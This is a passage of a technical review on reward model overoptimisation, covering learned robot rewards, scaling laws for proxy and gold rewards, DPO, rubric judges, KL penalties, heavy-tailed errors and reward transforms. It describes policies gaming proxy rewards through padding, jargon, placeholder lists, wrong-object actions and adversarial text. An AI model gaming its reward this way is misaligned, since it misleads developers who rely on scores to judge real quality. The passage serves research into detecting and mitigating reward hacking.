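*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used an off-the-shelf vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to decide whether a simulated robot had finished a task. In a nut-assembly task, the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never succeeded. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object. In a can-moving task, it correctly identified every real success in the demonstrations but also reported success in 26.1% of the clips where the task was unfinished.

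They then had a second model rewrite the instruction repeatedly and kept the versions that gave fewer errors on three demonstrations, counting each false success a hundred times as much as a missed one. With the final instruction, the model no longer produced any false successes on the can demonstrations, but it detected only 68.8% of the real ones. These figures are probably too favourable, because the same demonstrations were used to select the instruction. The performance of the trained policies is better evidence. The new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% on four other simulated tasks, and they worked about as well as a hand-written success test on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. Missing almost a third of the successes in the can task did less damage than rewarding failures, which is expected if false peaks are the more dangerous error.

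Robots trained with RoboReward almost never succeeded at those four simulated tasks, although it had improved training in its developers' own tests, which used different robots, cameras and tasks. A reward model's record on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

In these cases, measuring true success would have revealed the failure. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) found a failure that this check can miss. The study asked a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of three and trained it on scores from Robometer, another large visual reward model. The simulator recorded which drawer actually opened. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed but opened the upper drawer further. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

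| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

In the control, shown in the last row, the robot improved without opening the wrong drawer more often, so the learned rewards caused the increase. The researchers also ran the policies on a real arm without further training. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the original policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

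By the usual measure of accuracy, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success by the original policy above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Most of those failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise. When the comparison was with a wrong-drawer failure, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures.

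These averages are enough to predict roughly what training would do. The policy that maximises score minus a KL penalty multiplies the old probability of each behaviour by exp(r-hat/lambda), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Under light optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the overall average, so a failure can become more common even if it scores lower than success. With lambda at 0.5, and every attempt given the average score for its outcome, the formula gives 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures, both higher than before training. The real runs ended at 27% and 25%, although the formula only approximates the training that Luo and colleagues used. Both outcomes grew at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

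Stronger optimisation can lead to ordinary overoptimisation. In a restricted version of the drawer task, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed random inputs to the motion generator. Under one training algorithm, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell in both runs.

The researchers also tested the explanation in advance on a second task, in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. They used the original policy's attempts and their scores to predict that training would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements but not in the other two. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the others. The rule was right in all nine such studies, seven of which had predictions made before training. All nine used the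 same two simulated tasks, so it is still unknown how well the rule works elsewhere.

The original policy already chose the wrong drawer or cube at times, and training made these mistakes more frequent, as with the light books in Eli Tyre's example. The fault in Robometer looks more like linked features. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one, so its scores reflected the action but not which object the instruction meant. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object, which would separate the action from the object.

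They also confirmed that the false reward came from changes to objects the instruction didn't name. After each attempt, they returned those objects to their starting positions in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. With this reward, wrong-cube stacks fell from 20% to zero in the arrangement where they had previously risen sharply, and success rose from 19% to 82%. When they rendered the final scene again without moving anything back, the wrong behaviour still increased in both tasks.

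## How far can a language model be optimised before its answers get worse?

In the game and robot experiments, a simulator recorded what happened. No such record exists of whether a chatbot's answer is good, so anyone tracking true reward during training has to keep asking people. The differences between one stage of training and the next are often small, so detecting them takes many judgements. In a 2022 study, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a second reward model, and researchers still use the study's formulas.

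### Replacing the raters with a gold reward model

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the score of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which it calls the gold reward model, as the true reward. A language model generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one in every pair. The labels therefore had none of the random errors that human labels have. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to fit smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 for testing.

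They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the new answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (alpha − beta × d)

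reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (alpha − beta × log d)

The researchers fitted the constants alpha and beta separately for each method and reward model. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score, with the original policy at zero.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a reason why d is a more natural unit than KL divergence. They prove that if the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed, a policy K nats from the starting model can raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, or about 1.41 × d. Alpha measures how much of that possible gain best-of-n initially achieves with the proxy, and beta measures how quickly the gain declines.

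Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right at the start of training.

### Where the gold score peaks

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is alpha − 2 × beta × d, so the peak is at

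d = alpha / (2 × beta)

and the gold score is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is alpha − beta × log d − beta, so the peak is at

d = exp(alpha/beta − 1)

and the score is back to zero about 2.7 times as far out.

Suppose that alpha is 1 and beta is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, and returns to zero when d is 5, which is 25 nats. To convert nats into a number of answers, Gao and colleagues use

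KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The first term alone would be exact if the system always returned an answer from the top 1/n of what the model writes. The second corrects for the best of n answers sometimes falling below the top 1/n.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
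| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

With these made-up constants, the first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 answers loses only 7% of the gain. Nobody would draw enough answers to lose all of it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from where the last one ended. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly doubled d.

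The peak for reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to the constants. If alpha is 1, lowering beta from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak in the gold score from 7.4 to 20 nats.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. Changes to a policy that affect neither score, such as switching from British to American spelling, still add to the KL divergence. A limit in nats that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for another.

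### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, alpha and beta changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, alpha stayed almost the same and beta fell, so larger reward models did not help much early in training but delayed the decline in gold score.

The amount of data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a cross-entropy loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the held-out loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the proxies needed more comparisons rather than more training. Above about 2,000 comparisons, extra data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found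 no simple formula for the effect.

Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a relation between the peak gold score and the number of comparisons used to fit the proxy. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score. This peak rose linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the linear fit explained 99.2% of the variation.

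This growth is very slow. A developer who went from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would need about 1.2 billion to get the same improvement again. A formula with the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%) and would require only 150 million. The square-root formula fitted the larger proxies better, but returns diminish steeply under both.

Their theory also suggests how far to optimise. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so by the earlier limit on the highest of many normal draws, the data cap the possible gain at about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. A KL divergence of K also caps it, at √(2K). Raising one limit far above the other achieves little, so the KL budget should grow with log M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats.

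The theory assumes that comparing answers gives no information about any other answer, whereas developers rely on reward models to generalise to similar answers, so the formula's close fit is a little surprising. The experiments used no human ratings and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. The larger policy began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is weak evidence that stronger models do not exploit a reward model faster. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and the researchers warn that the pattern might not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward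 model on purpose.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports tests of a KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, runs with the penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without it, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made the policy converge sooner, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The paper cautions that this result may depend on its training settings.

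Fresh comparisons should help more. Suppose the developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each. If alpha and beta stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k) × (alpha − beta × log(d/k)), and the total is

gold score = d × (alpha − beta × log d + beta × log k)

The gain from retraining is beta × d × log k, where k is the number of rounds. With alpha at 1, beta at 0.5 and d at 2.72, one round gives a gold score of 1.36, two give 2.30 and four give 3.24. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

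Taken literally, the formula implies that the highest achievable gold score is proportional to k, so enough rounds would raise it without limit. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes later work in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, though the benefit shrank with each round.

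### Why the score falls, and what a gold model can't show

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy misjudges answers unlike those in its training comparisons. Their example is a proxy that learns that longer is always better, like the straight line fitted to the four length ratings. In other experiments with the same prompts, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Beta falls smoothly as proxies get larger, which they interpret as larger proxies gradually getting better at scoring unfamiliar answers. That is plausible, but they did not measure how unfamiliar the answers were, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the decline came from errors on familiar answers that became more common.

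*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the Reddit project, gives more direct evidence about length. Its researchers asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher about as often as other people preferred it. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version about three-quarters of the time, but the reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. More recently, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit.

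The gold model makes these experiments affordable, but they measure only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. They miss any difference between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, a policy can exploit it and the gold score will go up.

One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. By the study's definition, the pothole answer is better than the sponge. (Scores on a single prompt jump about like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages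 over many prompts.)

Human raters have seen the same rise and fall, however. Two years before Gao and colleagues' study, researchers on the Reddit project trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, until higher predictions went with worse summaries. At a KL divergence of 250 nats, the summaries were long, poor and full of odd phrases, though they still gave the gist of the post.

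The researchers optimised the project's final policy much less, and its results show that optimisation need not make the reward model unreliable. The larger reward model agreed with raters on 69.7% of pairs of summaries written by the policy before reinforcement learning and on 62.3% of pairs written afterwards. But the raters' agreement with one another also fell, from about 71% to 60%. The later summaries seem to have been harder to tell apart, and the reward model matched a rater's choices at least as well as a second rater would have.

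### Training on comparisons without a reward model

A developer can also skip the separate reward model. The formula applied to the drawer experiment, which multiplies each old probability by exp(r-hat/lambda), also works in reverse, so any trained policy implies a score for each answer:

implied score = lambda × log(new probability / old probability)

apart from a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this implied score into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it fits the comparisons. The policy then serves as its own reward model.

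DPO does not avoid overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of lambda. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against human-written ones. As KL divergence increased, the share of wins generally rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most models performed best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and then got worse, so seeing the same comparisons repeatedly can't have been the cause.

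The 1-billion-parameter models got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model showed little or no decline. At the same lambda, the IPO model stayed closer to the original policy than models trained with the other methods, so it may not have moved far enough to reach its peak performance.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them equally well. The results therefore support measuring optimisation in d rather than KL divergence, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas. The decline remained after correcting for length, so the policies exploited something besides length.

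Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers missing from the comparisons. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible answers. Two raters disagree about which of the first two is better, and nobody has seen the third. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two. If the original policy gave those two equal probability, a new policy that writes each of them half the time has the same loss as one that writes each 1% of the time and the third answer 98% of the time. The missing comparison therefore leaves DPO's policy itself undetermined, whereas with an ordinary reward model it leaves a score undetermined, which the policy might never exploit.

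*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on a fixed KL limit in nats. It tested a method that rewards variety in the answers instead of penalising distance from the original policy. The model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimised at a KL divergence where the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse. With an ordinary KL penalty, the largest model remained stable and stayed close to the original policy.

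### Measurements from 2026

Many developers now train language models with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. Another language model, the judge, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. This avoids fitting a reward model, but the judge is still an imperfect substitute for a careful reader.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on benchmarks not used in training and graded the answers with both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which is why developers don't use it for every training step.

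On the medical benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between the two judges' scores had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. The other runs showed the same pattern.

| Parameters | Medical, best gold score | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best gold score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
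|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The reward on the training prompts averaged between 93% and 98% over those late steps, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the training was going very well.

Yang and colleagues argue that a difference in strictness between the judges can't explain the decline, because a judge that always scores too low by the same amount would lower the whole curve without changing its shape. They admit that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes. This is unlikely to explain all of the decline, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

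Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only some of the time. For the largest model on science, this raised the gold score late in training by up to 7 points. The peak stayed about the same, and the score still fell 16.4 points from there by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy. A different method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, did worse on the medical benchmark than the unchanged rubric.

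As in the robot experiments, the more accurate judge is not always the better one to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models as judges that read two stories and said which was better, either directly or after reasoning. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, training against the judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak score from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge.

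In one run, researchers trained a reasoning judge until its accuracy on the fixed test rose from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from this judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803 but then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy that had learned from the untrained judge for the same number of steps. The policy that learned from a direct judge of the same size peaked at 961.

This contrasts with weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal test loss withstand optimisation about equally well. However, other factors could explain the difference between the two kinds of judge. They were also trained differently, and the gold judge answers directly, so it may have the same biases as other judges that do. A check with a different judge was inconclusive.

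*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports the fastest decline. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of a larger set of 320 questions, and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

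At step 45 the KL divergence was only 0.007 nats. Training software often reports this figure per token, and if it did so here, the divergence over a 300-token answer was about 2 nats. Even so, the decline began far earlier than Gao and colleagues' curves suggest.

### Rising, falling or both

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, average true reward changes direction at most once as n increases in best-of-n. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. For example, it rises throughout when the proxy's only error is a constant added to every score.

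*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can give five answers to a prompt, and two proxies score those answers with different errors.

| Answer | Original probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
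| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both proxies are nearly right about c, the best answer. Proxy A overrates two rare answers, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The next table gives the average results of best-of-n.

| Answers drawn | Score from proxy A | True reward using A | True reward using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
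| 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |

With proxy A, true reward more than doubles by the eighth draw, because the system usually finds c and seldom finds d or e. By 100 draws it nearly always finds d or e, and true reward is slightly lower than for a single random answer. The ideal KL-penalised policy behaves similarly. As lambda falls, its true reward rises to 0.67 and then drops, reaching 0.40 when lambda is 0.05. With proxy B, optimisation lowers true reward from the second draw onwards.

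On the original model's answers, proxy B is wrong by 0.46 on average and proxy A by 0.05, so an ordinary accuracy test would easily detect B's errors. A developer would reject B, keep A, and see real improvement for the first few draws.

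## Does keeping the policy near the data, or the reward within bounds, prevent false optima?

A developer who can't make the reward model accurate everywhere can still limit how far the policy moves or how high a score can go. Both limits take little compute, but neither depends on whether anyone has rated answers like the one being scored, so they hold back good unfamiliar answers along with bad ones.

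### What the KL penalty does

The usual way to limit movement is the KL penalty, with which training maximises average r-hat minus lambda times KL divergence. The best policy for this objective follows the formula already applied to the drawer experiment:

new probability = old probability × exp(r-hat / lambda) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r-hat/lambda) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r-hat and substituting the result into the objective shows why no policy does better. For any policy, the objective equals lambda × log Z minus lambda times that policy's KL divergence from the reweighted one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two policies are the same, so that is where the objective is highest.

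In the earlier example of a false peak, the bad answer scores 12 but is worth 2, while the good answer scores 8 and is worth 8. Suppose the starting policy writes the bad answer once in 1,000 times and the good one otherwise.

| Lambda | Share of bad answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 7.96 |
| 1 | 5% | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 2.0 |

Halving lambda from 1 to 0.5 raises the bad answer from a small share of the output to most of it. A developer who doesn't know how much the reward overrates that answer can't tell in advance whether a given lambda is low enough to let this happen.

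The penalty depends only on how likely an answer was at the start. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if two outputs were equally likely initially, the proxy reward alone determines which becomes more common. The penalty is also often very weak. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty's weight, lambda, at 0.005 in its main experiments. With that weight, 0.07 points of extra score make an answer about a million times more likely relative to the others in the ideal solution.

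Real training doesn't always behave like the ideal solution. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The path training takes also seems to matter. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy, from which they measure KL divergence, with the current one. In the ideal solution, each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r-hat/lambda), so k rounds should end at the same policy as one round with lambda/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the proxy rewards ended up roughly equal, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. The formula can't explain that difference, which the paper attributes to training dynamics.

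### Near the starting model is not near the ratings

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. People often describe it as keeping the policy close to the reward model's data, but the starting model's answers can be very different from that data. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used a public set of comparisons between answers from a model with 52 billion parameters. They measured KL divergence from a much smaller model, PaLM-2-XXS, after training it to imitate the preferred answers. A policy identical to that starting model would have a KL divergence of zero but could still write answers unlike any that people had compared.

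Even when the starting model wrote all the rated answers, raters saw only a sample of what it can write. If training shifts the model entirely to answers that it originally wrote once in 1,000 times, its KL divergence from the starting model is 6.9 nats. With lambda at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 points of reward, whether raters saw hundreds of such answers or none.

### When errors have heavy tails

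The formula for the best policy works only if Z is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where Z is infinite. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if very high scores become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper proves that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that score within the limit. That policy does so by very occasionally producing an outcome with an enormous score.

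Giving a probability of 0.001 to outcomes with a reward of 10,000 adds about 10 to a policy's average reward. The resulting KL divergence from the original policy depends on whether that policy gave such outcomes a probability of t^−2 (heavy-tailed) or e^−t (light-tailed), where t is the reward.

| Reward t | New probability | Added to the average | KL cost if it was t^−2 | KL cost if it was e^−t |
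|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 10 | 0.6 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | about 10 | 0.01 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | about 10 | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

The KL divergence needed for the same gain shrinks as the outcomes become more extreme if the tail is heavy, but stays at about 10 nats if the tail is light. The divergence is roughly the outcome's new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased. A more extreme outcome needs less probability to produce the same gain, but with the light tail the logarithm is nearly t, so its growth cancels that reduction.

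If the enormous scores are errors, the policy's true reward barely increases, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 it behaves as it did before. Kwa and colleagues show that when true reward is light-tailed, its average can't rise much above the starting value while the KL divergence is close to zero. Their results also cover language models, which write one token at a time but receive a score only for the finished text.

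The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. An outcome with an original probability of 10,000^−2 turns up on average once in 100 million samples, so a run that samples a few million answers would probably never produce it. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on how training proceeds.

They also prove that if true reward and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises average true reward without limit. The proxy is the sum of true reward and error, so the factor exp(r-hat/lambda) in the formula splits into one factor for true reward and another for error. Because the two are independent, the error's factor does not affect the distribution of true reward, which improves as it would if the policy had optimised true reward with the same lambda. The error only adds KL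 divergence. In the earlier example with normal distributions, where true reward had a variance of 4 and noise a variance of 1, average true reward rises by 4/lambda and the proxy by 5/lambda.

The weakest assumption is that errors are independent of true reward, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality and optimisation still fails. True reward has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors. They state that the average true reward of answers above a given score tends to 0 as that score rises. The correct limit is 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but with independent errors the average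 would have risen without limit.

### What the scores of real reward models look like

A reward model with a limited input length has a highest possible score, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they could still follow a heavy-tailed curve over the whole range that matters. Kwa and colleagues looked for this in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on generated text looked approximately normal, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

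Sampling reveals little about events much rarer than one in 30,000, so they also used an optimiser to search for high-scoring text. Its best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but was so unlikely under Llama that a policy writing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama. They report that this would raise the average score by 0.0257, though the scores they give imply 0.019; either gain is tiny. A policy the same distance from Llama could instead write only answers that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary output.

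Their search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, and Zhang, Huo and colleagues later found nonsense that a stronger reward model scored above GPT-5's answers. But a high score alone doesn't overcome a KL penalty. If a string has a log-probability of −1,340, as the best result did, and lambda is 0.1, its score must be about 134 points above the alternatives' before the ideal policy writes it often. The penalty therefore works well against gibberish but much less well against fluent bad habits, such as padding or needless lists, because the starting model already has them.

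Light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward should not cause overoptimisation, yet true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that large errors coincide with low true reward. They also allow that better searches might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors while the open models don't.

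### A ceiling on the reward

A developer can easily remove heavy tails by capping scores at some maximum. This is reasonable when the true reward is also limited, as a rating out of 10 is, but it can be harmful when the true reward has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its rewards were clipped. The cap also has to apply to each answer's score. If it applies only to the average, rare answers with enormous scores can still raise the average to the cap by themselves.

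A ceiling on the reward doesn't correct how it ranks the answers. The straight line fitted to the four length ratings, r-hat = 1.5 + 2x, where x is the length in hundreds of words, reaches 10 at x = 4.25. Clipping it at 10 gives every answer of 425 words or more the same score, so the false peak at 1,000 words widens into a false plateau that starts at 425 words.

A plateau in the clipped reward is still an improvement if training also includes a KL penalty, because answers with equal scores then keep the relative frequencies they had under the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy writes 430-word answers 100 times as often as 1,000-word answers. Clipping gives both the same score, so that ratio stays at 100 whatever the penalty weight lambda is. Without clipping, the longer answer scores 11.4 points more, and with lambda at 1 the policy ends up writing it about 900 times as often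 as the shorter one.

The effect of a reward ceiling depends heavily on where it is set. In the previous section's five-answer example, proxy A's scores never exceeded 1, yet optimising it still ruined the policy. The next table shows the effect of lower ceilings on proxy A, with a KL penalty so weak that the policy writes only the answers tied for the top score, in their original proportions.

| Ceiling on proxy A | Answers tied for the top score | Average true reward |
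|---|---|---|
| None | e | 0.10 |
| 0.92 | d, e | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | c, d, e | 0.79 |
| 0.45 | b, c, d, e | 0.62 |

With the ceiling at 0.80, even very strong optimisation gives a policy more than twice as good as the original, which averaged 0.31. The ceiling works because the starting model often wrote c, the best answer, and rarely wrote the overrated d and e. If it had written e more often than c, the same ceiling would have produced a policy that mostly writes e.

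### Sigmoids and log-sigmoids

A smooth curve that flattens at high scores avoids a sudden cut-off. Wang and colleagues derive one from a statement of what training is for. They call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to some reference answer to the same prompt, and they want the policy to produce what the starting model would write given that the answer is good. That means multiplying each old probability by the probability that the answer is good, raised to the power 1/lambda to control the strength. The KL-penalised solution multiplies it by exp(reward/lambda). The two match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability of being good, which under the Bradley-Terry model is

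transformed reward = log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r-hat − reference score))))

The transformed score rises point for point with r-hat when r-hat is far below the reference score, then flattens and approaches zero when r-hat is far above it. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With lambda at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. With lambda at 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09. Few reward models can reliably distinguish such answers, so most of the 11-billion-fold increase would reflect error in the reward model.

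Wang and colleagues tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference was the score that 15% of the starting model's answers to the prompt would exceed. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". At every KL divergence tested, the policy trained on transformed rewards beat the starting model more often than the policy trained on raw rewards did. It also made less use of two known tricks, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. One of the two judges was a larger reward model fitted to the same comparisons, so it may share the smaller one's errors, but the other, a general language model, also favoured the transformed rewards.

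Subtracting the reference score without applying the curve changed nothing, as expected from the formula, in which a constant for each prompt cancels out. Applying the curve without subtracting the reference score made results worse, probably because the arbitrary zero point differs between prompts, which makes a fixed threshold too strict for some and too lenient for others.

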